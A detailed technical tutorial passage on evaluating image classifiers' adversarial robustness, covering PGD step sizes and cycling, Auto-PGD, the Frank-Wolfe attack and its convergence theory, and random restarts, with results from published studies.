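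In N steps of size α, a pixel can move by at most αN. It must move ε to get from its original value to the edge of the ball, and 2ε to cross from one side to the other. If αN is less than ε, an attack that starts at the original image can't reach the edge. After five steps with α = 0.01, the two-pixel attack has only reached (0.45, 1.00), where the margin is 0.10. It needs nine steps to find a misclassified point.

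Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) ran into this problem in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. They attacked a small neural network that detects malicious network traffic, and found that ten steps of PGD did less damage than one step of FGSM when the step size α was 0.02 or less. They averaged accuracy over radii from 0 to 0.30, measured in standard deviations of each input feature. The average was 0.713 under FGSM. Under ten steps of PGD, it was 0.776 with α = 0.005, 0.761 with 0.01, 0.724 with 0.02, 0.679 with 0.05 and 0.674 with 0.10.

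Rajhans and Khawarev blame the clipping at small radii and say that ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.30. The steps actually add up to 0.10, so at the largest radius, 0.30, the attack could cover only a third of the distance to the edge. Their suggested remedy, α = ε/N, lets a pixel reach the edge only if every step goes in the same direction. Mądry and colleagues tested a range of radii with 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, which is enough to reach the edge from any starting point and still move along it.

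Steps can also be too large. With α = 2ε, every step moves each pixel with a non-zero gradient to one end of its interval, wherever it was before. If no gradient coordinate is zero, the attack then visits only corners of the box. Croce and Hein found this step size much worse than smaller ones on most models. It did best on a few defences that probably distort the loss so much that ordinary gradient ascent fails, and they liken the attack in those cases to an informed random search.

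Between these extremes, the best step size varies from model to model. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared step sizes from ε down to ε/75 over 150 iterations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ε/10 did best on average. Croce and Hein compared ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, on 43 models, and ε/4 with momentum was most often the strongest. An evaluator who uses a fixed step size should therefore try several.

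The table shows how far published settings allow a pixel to travel.

| Setting | Step size | Steps | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajhans and Khawarev, default at ε = 0.30 | ε/30 | 10 | 0.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | ε/30 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | ε/4 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 evaluation | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |
| *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* | ε/10 | 150 | 15ε |
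| Doldo and colleagues | ε/4 | 1,000 | 250ε |

Too few steps make a network look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 50.0% accuracy against 7 steps and 45.8% against 20. The overestimate can be far larger for other defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined a defence that combines several networks and had a reported accuracy of 48%. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and using 250 lowered it to 10%. More steps made no further difference.

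*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting the attack's success against the number of steps until the curve levels off, then doubling the number of steps to check that success doesn't rise. The number needed is roughly proportional to ε/α. Extra steps only add computing time, provided the attack saves its best point. But a level curve shows only that this attack, with this step size, has stopped improving.

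### Cycles and early stopping

PGD with a fixed step size α can stop improving because it cycles through the same points. Suppose the loss along one edge of the box peaks between two points that are α apart. A step from the first point passes the peak and lands on the second, and the next step returns to the first. Doldo and colleagues observed such cycles often, always on the boundary of the ball. In one run on a CIFAR-10 network, PGD began alternating between two points after 845 steps, and in another it entered a cycle of four points after 934.

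Each step of plain PGD depends only on the current point, so if the attack returns to a point it has visited before, it will repeat the same sequence forever. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack as soon as this happens. On all 12 models they tested, this gave the same accuracy as running the full 1,000 steps. It cut the number of steps by 42% to 92% on five ImageNet models, but by under 2% on two of the four CIFAR-100 models, where cycles were rare. The shortcut isn't valid for networks with random components, because the gradient at the same point can differ between visits.

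Stopping at the first misclassified point saves even more computation on inputs where the attack succeeds. The median number of steps to success was two or three on every model, although Doldo and colleagues note that some images need thousands. Stopping early doesn't affect the measured accuracy, but it prevents the attack from finding a point with an even lower margin, which can matter for a network whose outputs vary randomly.

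Momentum reduces the back-and-forth movement. In the version that Croce and Hein use, each move is three quarters of the new clipped sign step plus a quarter of the previous move. If the gradient keeps the same sign, a pixel away from its limits soon moves by α per step, as in plain PGD. If the sign alternates, the previous move partly cancels the new one, and the size of each move, v, settles at 0.6α, the solution of v = 0.75α − 0.25v. The pixel still oscillates, so the attack has to shorten its steps to get closer to the peak.

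*WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) broke up the cycles with randomness instead, drawing a separate step size for every pixel at every step, uniformly between 0 and twice the chosen average. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, 100 such steps reduced accuracy to 91.68%, while 500 steps of ordinary PGD reduced it only to 91.91%. On the CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 20 steps, random step sizes reduced accuracy to 45.92%, compared with 47.04% for ordinary PGD. With 100 steps, they hardly helped (45.20% against 45.29%).

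### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's adaptive version of PGD, starts with a step size of α = 2ε to explore the box and halves it when progress slows. It uses the momentum rule above and checks progress at fixed points in the run. The first check comes after 22% of the steps, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checks fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

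At each check, the attack halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss;
- the attack did not halve the step at the last check, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

At step 22, for example, the first condition holds if 16 or fewer of the 22 steps raised the loss. The second condition detects cycles that the first can miss. A cycle of three small rises and one large fall raises the loss on 75% of its steps but keeps returning to the same points.

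After halving the step size, the attack continues from the point with the highest loss so far. If it halves the step size at every check up to step 93, the last steps have size ε/64. For a radius of 8 pixel levels, the step size shrinks from 16 levels to an eighth of a level.

With Auto-PGD, the evaluator chooses only the number of steps. Using more steps lengthens the exploration phase, so the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with the strongest of their six fixed-step settings on each of 43 models. Auto-PGD gave a lower accuracy on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the cases where it did worse were on defences where steps of 2ε worked best.

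Doldo and colleagues dispute this advantage. Their fixed-step PGD beat Auto-PGD on five of seven CIFAR models, and on four of those by more than seven points. But one of their figures looks wrong. They report 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD for a network by Carmon and colleagues, while Croce and Hein obtained 61.74% for the same network, loss and radius, and Sriramanan and colleagues obtained 61.81%. The large gaps may therefore come from a fault in how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD.

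### The loss landscape and the universal-adversary claim

PGD can only find a local maximum, so its value as a test depends on how much the local maxima differ. To study this, Mądry and colleagues attacked both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, using five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the ball around it and ran it until the cross-entropy loss levelled off.

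The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range, with no outliers, and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. In a separate set of 20 runs per image, the loss rose in a similar way each time and levelled off after a small number of steps.

The runs found more than one maximum. Their final points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the changes to the image were nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The ball therefore seemed to contain many maxima of similar height.

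From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack would find much better maxima than PGD, which they called a universal first-order adversary. A first-order attack uses gradients of the loss with respect to the input but no higher derivatives. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD should resist every other first-order attack too.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. It covered only ten images and a few networks, and it could not rule out isolated peaks with higher loss. Runs with similar final losses can also have different outcomes, because the loss at which the network makes a mistake may lie within their narrow range. On the paper's own MNIST network, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 91.8% with one starting point and 89.3% with 20.

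The conjecture also depends on cross-entropy being the right loss to maximize. Croce and Hein tested a network that kept 71.40% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. The same method reduced its accuracy to 37.54% when it used the targeted DLR loss and nine runs instead of one. Both attacks are first-order, but the network's resistance to the first didn't carry over to the second.

The search path can also matter. Repeated runs of PGD did not reduce the accuracy of the combined networks in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* below 7%. Accuracy fell to 0% under an attack that starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers.

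Finally, the gradients have to be informative. Mądry and colleagues later reported that PGD greatly overestimated their MNIST network's robustness to changes of limited Euclidean length, possibly because the network had learned to threshold its input pixels, which hides the gradient. An attack that used only the network's decisions was much more effective. Within the L-infinity ball, Croce and Hein reduced the same network's accuracy to 88.56% with Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced it only to 90.57%. Square Attack matched or beat every gradient-based attack on all nine MNIST models they tested. These results don't contradict a claim about first-order attacks, but they show that a network can resist PGD and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

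The conjecture is closer to true for ordinary adversarially trained networks that classify colour photographs. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.75%, and the full AutoAttack lowered it only to 44.04%. For four of the five ImageNet models that Doldo and colleagues tested, 1,000 steps of plain PGD came within one percentage point of the accuracy that RobustBench reports from its full set of attacks. On CIFAR-100 the difference was as large as seven points.

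## Running the Frank-Wolfe attack and deciding when to use it

The Frank-Wolfe attack doesn't need PGD's projection because each step moves only part of the way towards a corner of the feasible box. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* that projection tends to leave PGD's images at or near the edge of the ball, and that a method without projection could fool the network with smaller changes.

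### The linear oracle and the update

Let δ be the current change to the image, x′ − x, and let g be the gradient of the attack loss at x′. According to the linear approximation, replacing δ with another change v raises the loss by

g₁(v₁ − δ₁) + g₂(v₂ − δ₂) + … + gₙ(vₙ − δₙ).

Since δ is fixed, the attacker only has to maximise g₁v₁ + … + gₙvₙ over the permitted changes v. The step that solves this problem is called the linear oracle. In the L-infinity ball, each vᵢ can be anywhere between −ε and ε, and the best choice is v = ε · sign(g), by the same argument as for FGSM.

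This corner may be far from the current point, and the linear approximation may be poor at that distance. The attack therefore moves only a fraction γ of the way, where γ is between 0 and 1:

δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γε · sign(g)

Each coordinate of the new change is a weighted average of two values between −ε and ε, so it also lies between them. The same reasoning works for the feasible box if the oracle uses the box's own limits, lᵢ and uᵢ. The full attack follows the same loop as PGD, including saving the point with the lowest margin, but it replaces the sign step and the clipping with two operations:

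1. Build the corner v: set coordinate i to uᵢ if gᵢ is positive, to lᵢ if gᵢ is negative, and to its current value if gᵢ is zero.
2. Replace the current point with (1 − γ) times itself plus γ times v.

Chen and colleagues instead use the corner of the ball, which may lie outside the range of valid pixel values, and clip the image to that range after each step. Sriramanan and colleagues do the same in GAMA-FW. Both versions therefore need a projection, but the clipping takes almost no computation.

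To compare the update with PGD's, we can write it as

δ ← δ + γε · sign(g) − γδ.

The middle term is a PGD step of size γε. The last term pulls every pixel back towards its original value, more strongly the further it has moved. A pixel at its original value moves by γε. A pixel at the edge of the ball stays there if the gradient points outwards, but moves by 2γε if it points inwards.

The rule for building v treats zero gradients separately. If gᵢ is zero, every value of vᵢ is equally good for the linear approximation, but the usual formula moves the pixel back towards its original value because sign(gᵢ) is 0. When cross-entropy saturates and the whole gradient rounds to zero, PGD leaves the image unchanged, but a Frank-Wolfe attack using the sign formula gradually undoes its earlier changes.

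### The two-pixel example with Frank-Wolfe

In the two-pixel example used for PGD, the gradient of the attack loss is (−3, 1) everywhere, so the oracle returns the same corner of the feasible box, (0.40, 1.00), at every step. With γ = 0.5, each step halves the remaining distance to it:

| Step | Point | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.95) | 0.30 |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.975) | 0.125 |
| 2 | (0.425, 0.9875) | 0.0375 |
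| 3 | (0.4125, 0.99375) | −0.00625 |

After three steps, the point is misclassified. It is still strictly inside the ball, because the pixels have changed by 0.0875 and 0.04375 and the limit is 0.1. PGD also took three steps but ended at the corner, where the margin is −0.05. More Frank-Wolfe steps with γ = 0.5 would approach the corner without reaching it.

If the oracle optimizes over the ball alone, as in Chen and colleagues' version, it returns (0.40, 1.05), and the second pixel reaches 1.00 after one step. The margins are then 0.10, 0.025 and −0.0125.

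The number of steps the attack needs depends heavily on γ. With γ = 0.1 and the oracle for the feasible box, the margin is still 0.072 after ten steps, and the attack needs 19 steps to find a misclassified point. With γ = 1, it reaches the corner in one step.

### A weighted average of corners

Applying the update repeatedly shows what the final change consists of. Let cₜ be the corner that the oracle returns at step t, counting from 0. If the attack starts at δ₀ and uses γ = 0.5, then after three steps

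δ₃ = 0.125δ₀ + 0.125c₀ + 0.25c₁ + 0.5c₂.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, give the general formula. After K steps, the weight of corner cₜ is

wₜ = γₜ(1 − γₜ₊₁)(1 − γₜ₊₂) … (1 − γ_{K−1}),

and the weight of the starting point is the product of all the factors (1 − γ). The weights always add up to 1.

If the first step uses γ = 1, the starting point has no weight, so an attack that starts at the original image moves directly to c₀ = ε · sign(g). This is the FGSM point, so FGSM is the Frank-Wolfe attack with one full step.

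Tsiligkaridis and Roberts use γₜ = c/(c + t), where c is a constant greater than 1. For c = 2, the values are 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, and the corners' weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : … : K. The table compares this schedule with two fixed values of γ for a ten-step attack that starts from the original image. The last column shows the furthest any pixel can have moved.

| γ | Weight of the start | Weight of the first corner | Weight of the last corner | Largest possible change |
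|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.349 | 0.039 | 0.100 | 0.651ε |
| 0.5 throughout | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.999ε |
| 2/(2 + t) | 0 | 0.018 | 0.182 | ε |

With γ fixed at 0.1, the attack cannot reach the outer third of the ball in ten steps, even if the gradient never changes sign. PGD has the same problem when its step size is too small to reach the edge. An evaluator can check for this by computing 1 − (1 − γ)ᴺ, the share of ε that a pixel can cover in N steps. Covering 95% of ε takes five steps with γ = 0.5 and 29 with γ = 0.1.

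A fixed γ can also make the attack oscillate. Suppose the loss peaks where a pixel has its original value. With γ = 0.5, the pixel can keep jumping between ε/3 above and ε/3 below that value, because each step goes past the peak and the next gradient points back. With γ = 0.1, the jumps are between ε/19 above and ε/19 below. The attack should therefore use a large γ at first, to cross the box, and a smaller one later, to settle near a peak.

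### The Frank-Wolfe gap

The linear oracle also measures how much further the attack could climb according to the linear approximation. The Frank-Wolfe gap is the predicted rise from the current point to the best corner. For the ball, it is

G = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates and ⟨δ, g⟩ is δ₁g₁ + … + δₙgₙ. The attack has already computed both g and δ, so the gap costs almost nothing.

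The gap is never negative, because the attack could always choose the current point instead of a corner. It is zero exactly when the current point is stationary, meaning that no permitted direction raises the linear approximation. An evaluator can stop the attack when the gap falls below a chosen threshold, and the same test works for a point found by PGD. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts describe earlier work that used the gap to adapt the number of PGD steps for each image during adversarial training.

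The gap formula for the feasible box is slightly different. It multiplies each |gᵢ| by the distance from the current value to the end of the interval in the gradient's direction, then adds up the results. In the two-pixel example, this gives 0.35 at the start, then 0.175, 0.0875 and 0.04375. At the corner (0.40, 1.00) it gives zero, as it should. The ball formula gives 0.05 there because it allows the second pixel to rise to 1.05, so a stopping test based on the ball formula might never end the run.

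If the attack loss is concave, the gap also limits how much higher the loss can be anywhere in the box. Suppose the loss is the negative margin and its current value is −0.30. A gap of 0.20 would prove that the margin is at least 0.10 everywhere, so the box contains no counterexample. Neural network losses are not generally concave, so a small gap does not prove that the box is free of counterexamples.

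A vanishing gradient can also bring the gap close to zero. In the earlier example with scores of 400, 200 and 0, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, so the gap is zero before the attack has moved. Dividing the ball gap by ε‖g‖₁ removes the effect of the gradient's scale. The ratio is 1 at the original image and falls to 0 at the best corner. If the gradient is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined, so the evaluator can tell that the search has not converged.

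### The convergence theorem

Chen and colleagues proved that the smallest gap during a run of T steps is at most proportional to 1/√T, so taking four times as many steps halves this bound.

For the attack without momentum, the argument is short. Suppose there is a constant M such that the gradient never changes by more than M times the distance moved, measured in Euclidean length. A function with this property is called M-smooth. Its actual rise can fall short of the linear prediction by at most M/2 times the squared length of the step. The linear approximation predicts a rise of γG, and the step is no longer than γD, where D = 2ε√n is the Euclidean distance between opposite corners of the ball. Each step therefore changes the loss by at least

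γG − γ²MD²/2.

Let R be the difference between the highest loss in the ball and the loss at the start. The rises over T steps cannot add up to more than R, so the average gap is at most

R/(γT) + γMD²/2.

This bound on the average gap is smallest when γ = √(2R/(MD²T)), where it equals √(2MD²R/T). The smallest gap is at most the average, so the same bound applies to it.

The attack that Chen and colleagues analysed also uses momentum. It keeps a running average of the gradients, with weight β on the old average and 1 − β on the new gradient, and gives the signs of this average to the oracle. Their limit is √((3 − β)/(1 − β)) times the one above, or about 4.6 times for β = 0.9, the value they used in their white-box experiments. The theorem therefore gives a weaker guarantee with momentum, and the evidence for using it comes from experiments.

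An evaluator can't use the theorem to choose γ, because M and R are unknown. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful, because the gradient of a ReLU network can jump when a unit switches on or off, and no finite M allows for a jump. Chen and colleagues accept that the assumption fails for neural networks in general, but they cite evidence that batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, makes the loss much smoother. That evidence concerned changes to the network's weights, but they argue that it extends to changes to the input.

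The gap also shrinks more slowly on the L-infinity ball than on some other sets. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts cite a result that it shrinks in proportion to 1/T on strongly convex sets, such as Euclidean balls, whose boundaries curve everywhere. The L-infinity ball has flat faces, so the result does not apply to it.

Even when the theorem applies, it only guarantees that the attack comes close to a stationary point, which need not be a counterexample. In the one-input example used to motivate MultiTargeted, the gap is zero at the right-hand end of the permitted range, but the classifier is still correct there and the misclassified points are at the other end. The theorem also doesn't identify the step with the smallest gap, and that step may not have the lowest margin. This is another reason to save the lowest-margin point throughout the run.

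### Results on undefended networks

Chen and colleagues compared the attacks on undefended networks, using 1,000 test images from MNIST with ε = 0.3 and 250 validation images from ImageNet with ε = 0.05. All the attacks were targeted, so an attack succeeded only if the network predicted the chosen wrong class. MI-FGSM, by Dong and colleagues, adds momentum to repeated FGSM. Distortion in this table means the largest change to any pixel, averaged over images.

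| Attack | MNIST: success | Steps | Distortion | ImageNet: success | Steps | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.5% | 1 | 0.300 | 1.2% | 1 | 0.050 |
| PGD | 100% | 6.2 | 0.277 | 100% | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 4.0 | 0.279 | 100% | 5.0 | 0.049 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 100% | 3.3 | 0.256 | 100% | 4.8 | 0.019 |

On ImageNet, Frank-Wolfe needed about half as many steps as PGD and changed the pixels much less. But Chen and colleagues used momentum only in their Frank-Wolfe attack, not in PGD. MI-FGSM, which also uses momentum, needed 5.0 steps, so most of the reduction in steps probably came from momentum.

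The lower distortion largely reflects the step size. Chen and colleagues tuned each attack separately and chose γ = 0.1 for Frank-Wolfe on ImageNet, which keeps every pixel within 0.0205 of its original value for the first five steps. An average distortion of 0.019 is therefore close to the maximum. For PGD they chose a step of 0.03, which is large enough to reach the edge of the ball in two steps. The smallest PGD step they tried was 0.01, while Frank-Wolfe's first step with γ = 0.1 is 0.005. A PGD attack with steps of 0.004 would also have stayed within 0.02 for five steps, though they didn't test how often it would succeed. On MNIST, where they chose γ = 0.5, the two attacks' distortions were much closer.

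Smaller distortion makes no difference to robust accuracy at a fixed radius, because a counterexample at the edge of the ball refutes robustness as well as one near the centre. Distortion matters more to an evaluator who wants results at several radii, because a misclassified image at distance 0.019 is a counterexample for every radius from 0.019 upwards. A point well inside the box also leaves more room for rounding pixel values and can later help map a whole region of misclassified images.

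These results also can't show which attack is stronger, since every repeated attack succeeded on every image. Comparing their strength requires a network on which some attacks fail.

Chen and colleagues found larger differences in success when the attacker could see the network's scores but not its gradients. Their black-box version of Frank-Wolfe estimates the gradient from score changes along random directions. With at most 50,000 queries per image, its better variant succeeded on 98.4% of the ImageNet images and used 15,099 queries on average. NES-PGD, a PGD attack that also estimates gradients, succeeded on 88.0% with 26,303 queries. On MNIST, the success rates were 99.9% for Frank-Wolfe and 96.8% for NES-PGD. Frank-Wolfe's momentum was especially useful here because it averages out noise in the gradient estimates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Frank-Wolfe update.

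### Results on adversarially trained networks

Sriramanan and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in which PGD and Frank-Wolfe both used GAMA's loss and the same kind of random start. The two attacks were almost equally strong after 100 steps, differing by two images in 10,000 on the Carmon model. PGD was slightly stronger on seven of the ten networks and Frank-Wolfe on three. When they ran each attack five times and counted an image as broken if any run succeeded, PGD was stronger on nine networks, but never by more than 0.11 percentage points.

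The step schedules may help explain why the results are so close. GAMA-PGD's step size starts at 2ε and falls by a factor of 10 at steps 60 and 85, while GAMA-FW's γ starts at 0.5 and falls by a factor of 5 at the same steps. Both attacks therefore make large moves across the ball first and smaller ones later. Ignoring the clip to valid pixel values, about 5% of GAMA-FW's final perturbation comes from the corners it moves toward in the first 60 steps, 69% from those in the next 25 and 26% from those in the last 15.

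With only ten steps, Frank-Wolfe did better. The table shows the Zhang model's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | 10 steps, one run | 10 steps, five runs | 100 steps, one run | 100 steps, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 56.70% | 56.31% | 55.61% | 55.27% |
| PGD, probability margin | 54.87% | 54.68% | 53.94% | 53.80% |
| GAMA-PGD | 54.95% | 54.66% | 53.29% | 53.17% |
| GAMA-FW | 54.27% | 54.00% | 53.38% | 53.22% |

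One ten-step run of GAMA-FW lowered accuracy more than five runs of GAMA-PGD, which needed five times as many gradients. Sriramanan and colleagues attribute the advantage to faster convergence. But this result comes from one network, and other settings could change it, because an attack with so few steps has little chance to recover from a poor step size. Accuracy under GAMA-FW is also 0.89 points higher after ten steps than after 100, so the ten-step run gives a poor final estimate of robust accuracy.

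The choice of update also seems to make little difference in adversarial training. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained CIFAR-10 networks with each method, using between one and ten attack steps per image. With the same number of steps, the two methods took about the same time and produced networks with similar accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack.

### Distortion and changes of sign

Because a Frank-Wolfe change is a weighted average of corners, its Euclidean length shows how much the gradient's signs varied during the run. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts define the distortion ratio as this length divided by ε√n, the distance from the centre of the ball to a corner. Chen and colleagues use "distortion" to mean the largest change to a single pixel.

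Suppose an attack takes one step with γ = 1 and one with γ = 0.5. Its final change is halfway between two corners. A pixel with the same gradient sign at both steps ends at ε or −ε, while a pixel whose sign changed ends at its original value. If a share q of the pixels changed sign, the distortion ratio is

√(1 − q).

The ratio is 0.95 if 10% of the signs changed and 0.84 if 30% did. For longer runs that start with γ = 1, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts' theorem is equivalent to

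(distortion ratio)² = 1 − 4 · (sum over all pairs of steps t < r of wₜ · wᵣ · qₜᵣ),

where qₜᵣ is the share of pixels with different signs at steps t and r. The formula assumes that no gradient coordinate is exactly zero. A ratio of 1 means that no sign changed and the attack returned the same corner as FGSM.

To test this, they ran a 20-step Frank-Wolfe attack on three network architectures on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. The ratio was low for ordinary networks but close to 1 for adversarially trained ones. In both cases, the largest change to any pixel was close to ε. Frank-Wolfe's tendency to stay inside the ball therefore largely disappears on adversarially trained networks, which evaluators most often need to test.

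Tsiligkaridis and Roberts conclude that further steps add little once the ratio is high, because early and late points must be close together. However, their bound on the distance between the first and last points is too small. With two steps and γ equal to 1 and then 2/3, which their theorem allows, the true distance is √2 times their bound. The qualitative conclusion still holds with a larger constant.

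Even a few sign changes can affect robust accuracy. Sriramanan and colleagues measured 61.06% accuracy under single-step FGSM for a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Seven steps of PGD reduced it to 58.09%, 20 steps to 55.79% and 500 steps to 55.56%. A high distortion ratio is therefore not a good enough reason to use only one step.

A sudden fall in the ratio can reveal catastrophic overfitting, in which a network abruptly loses its resistance to attacks stronger than the one it was trained on. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts saw both happen at the same time in a network trained only on FGSM images. A two-step Frank-Wolfe attack was enough to show the change, even though it fooled the network on only 16% of images. More than 30% of signs changed between the attack's steps on networks that had failed in this way, compared with as few as 10% on more robust ones.

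PGD's distortion doesn't provide the same information, because a large step size pushes pixels to the edge of the ball regardless of later gradients. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found that comparing gradient directions directly may show catastrophic overfitting slightly more clearly. A low ratio is only a reason to investigate further, since undefended networks also have one.

### Momentum, away steps and pairwise steps

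An ordinary Frank-Wolfe step multiplies the weight of every earlier corner by 1 − γ, so a bad corner's weight shrinks gradually and reaches zero only if a later step uses γ = 1. Two variants reduce the weight of bad corners more directly, but they have to store the corners and their weights.

In the away-step variant, the attack can move away from the worst corner in the current average. Suppose a change is 70% corner A and 30% corner B, and the gradient shows that B is now the worse of the two. An away step reduces B's weight and increases A's. The pairwise variant instead moves weight from B to the new corner the oracle returns and leaves A's weight unchanged.

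Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, tested the momentum and away-step variants. Their comparison tables cover the L1 ball, in which the absolute changes to all coordinates sum to at most ε. The only L-infinity results are for FGSM, included as a reference.

On a ResNet-56 with 94.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10, ten steps at an L1 radius of 64/255 lowered accuracy to 92.08% with ordinary Frank-Wolfe, 92.13% with momentum and 92.10% with away steps, so the variants brought no benefit. PGD lowered accuracy only to 94.19% and took about 100 times as long per image as ordinary Frank-Wolfe.

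This ranking doesn't carry over to L-infinity attacks because the two balls have different shapes. The perturbation at a corner of the L1 ball changes only one coordinate, the one with the steepest gradient, whereas a corner of the L-infinity ball changes all of them. The ten-step Frank-Wolfe attack in the L1 ball changed fewer than three coordinates on average. Projection onto the L1 ball also requires a special procedure, but projection onto the L-infinity ball is a simple clip, so avoiding it with Frank-Wolfe saves little time.

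One of Korotkova and Katrutsa's results also appears to be a copying error. They report that ten steps of ordinary Frank-Wolfe reduced a vision transformer's accuracy from 97.28% to 94.0%, 93.62%, 93.09% and 92.08% at four radii, and changed 2.78 coordinates on average. All five numbers are identical to those for the ResNet-56. Five steps of the same attack never reduced the transformer's accuracy below 97.21%, and ten steps with momentum never reduced it below 97.22%. Their claim that ordinary Frank-Wolfe is by far the strongest attack on the transformer depends on the suspect numbers.

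### Choosing between Frank-Wolfe and PGD

With a budget of 100 steps or more, an evaluator can use either method. On the Zhang model, the choice of loss made far more difference than the choice between GAMA-PGD and GAMA-FW, so it is probably more useful to work on choosing the loss than the update. Auto-PGD is a convenient default because it adjusts its own step size and its results are easier to compare with published figures.

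Frank-Wolfe is more attractive for very short attacks. For example, an evaluator could screen a large test set with ten steps per image, then run longer attacks on the unbroken images. The evidence for this advantage comes from a single network, so the evaluator should first run both methods on a small sample, trying several values of γ and several PGD step sizes. Otherwise the comparison may only show which method had the better settings.

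It is reasonable to start Frank-Wolfe with γ = 1 or 0.5 and use smaller values later in the run. Small values throughout make sense only if the evaluator wants images close to the original and has enough steps to search the rest of the box afterwards. Switching between projected gradient descent and Frank-Wolfe is unlikely to help if the gradients are uninformative, because both attacks rely on the gradients' signs.

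## Random seeds, starting points and restarts

Plain PGD and the basic Frank-Wolfe attack are deterministic given a starting point, so if a run fails on an input, another run from the same point will fail too. Evaluators therefore run the attack several times from randomly drawn starting points. Each additional run is called a restart, and the random seed determines which starting points are drawn.

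The attack's starting point is one of four sources of randomness in an evaluation. The word "seed" can refer to any of them, but varying each one tests something different, and the results need to be combined in different ways.

| Source of randomness | What varying it shows | How to combine the results |
|---|---|---|
| The attack's starting point | Whether earlier runs missed a counterexample | Count an input as broken if any run breaks it |
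| Random layers in the defence | How often the defence misclassifies a given point | Measure the error rate at that point over fresh draws |
| The sample of test inputs | How much the accuracy depends on which inputs the evaluator picked | Average over the inputs and give the sampling error |
| The seed used in training | How much robustness varies between networks trained in the same way | Evaluate each network fully, then give the mean and spread |

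Software often uses a single seed for several sources of randomness. An evaluator should give each source its own seed, because resetting a shared seed before every run could make the attack start from the same point each time or make the defence's random layers repeat the same draws.

### Where to start

The original image is the simplest starting point, but it allows only one distinct run. The first step also depends entirely on the gradient at that image, and that gradient can be misleading. Sriramanan and colleagues add random noise before the single attack step they use in training, to avoid possible gradient masking near the original image.

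The usual alternative is uniform noise, where the attacker draws each pixel's value at random from its interval in the feasible box. Another is a random corner, where the attacker moves each pixel by +ε or −ε with equal probability, then clips the image to the valid range. GAMA starts from random corners. Its inventors argue that the gradient is more reliable farther from the original image, and that the corners represent every direction a sign step can take.

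If we ignore the limits at 0 and 1, a uniform start is typically 0.58ε√n from the original image in Euclidean distance, and a corner is exactly ε√n away. Random corners are also more spread out than uniform starts. Two corners are typically 1.41ε√n apart, compared with 0.82ε√n for two uniform starts.

The choice of starting point matters less if the first step goes all the way to a corner of the ball, as it does in Frank-Wolfe with γ = 1 and usually in PGD with α = 2ε. Two runs from different starts will then be more similar the more the signs of their first gradients agree.

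Starting points that are far apart as images can give almost the same class scores, because the effects of random changes to thousands of pixels largely cancel out, as the comparison between FGSM and random noise showed. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) found that the average distance between the lists of class scores at two uniform starts was only 0.38 on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

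Their alternative, output-diversified initialisation (ODI), chooses starts with different scores. For each restart it works as follows.

1. Draw a weight wₖ for each class k, uniformly between −1 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of w₁s(x′, 1) + w₂s(x′, 2) + … + w_C s(x′, C) at the current point, where C is the number of classes.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of its gradient sign, then clip the image to the feasible box.
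4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 once with the same weights.
5. Start PGD, or another attack, from the resulting point.

For example, with weights of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.7 for three classes, the two steps mainly raise the third class's score and lower the second's. The next restart draws new weights and moves the scores in another direction. The weights don't depend on the true class, so some starts may make the network more confident in the correct answer before the attack begins.

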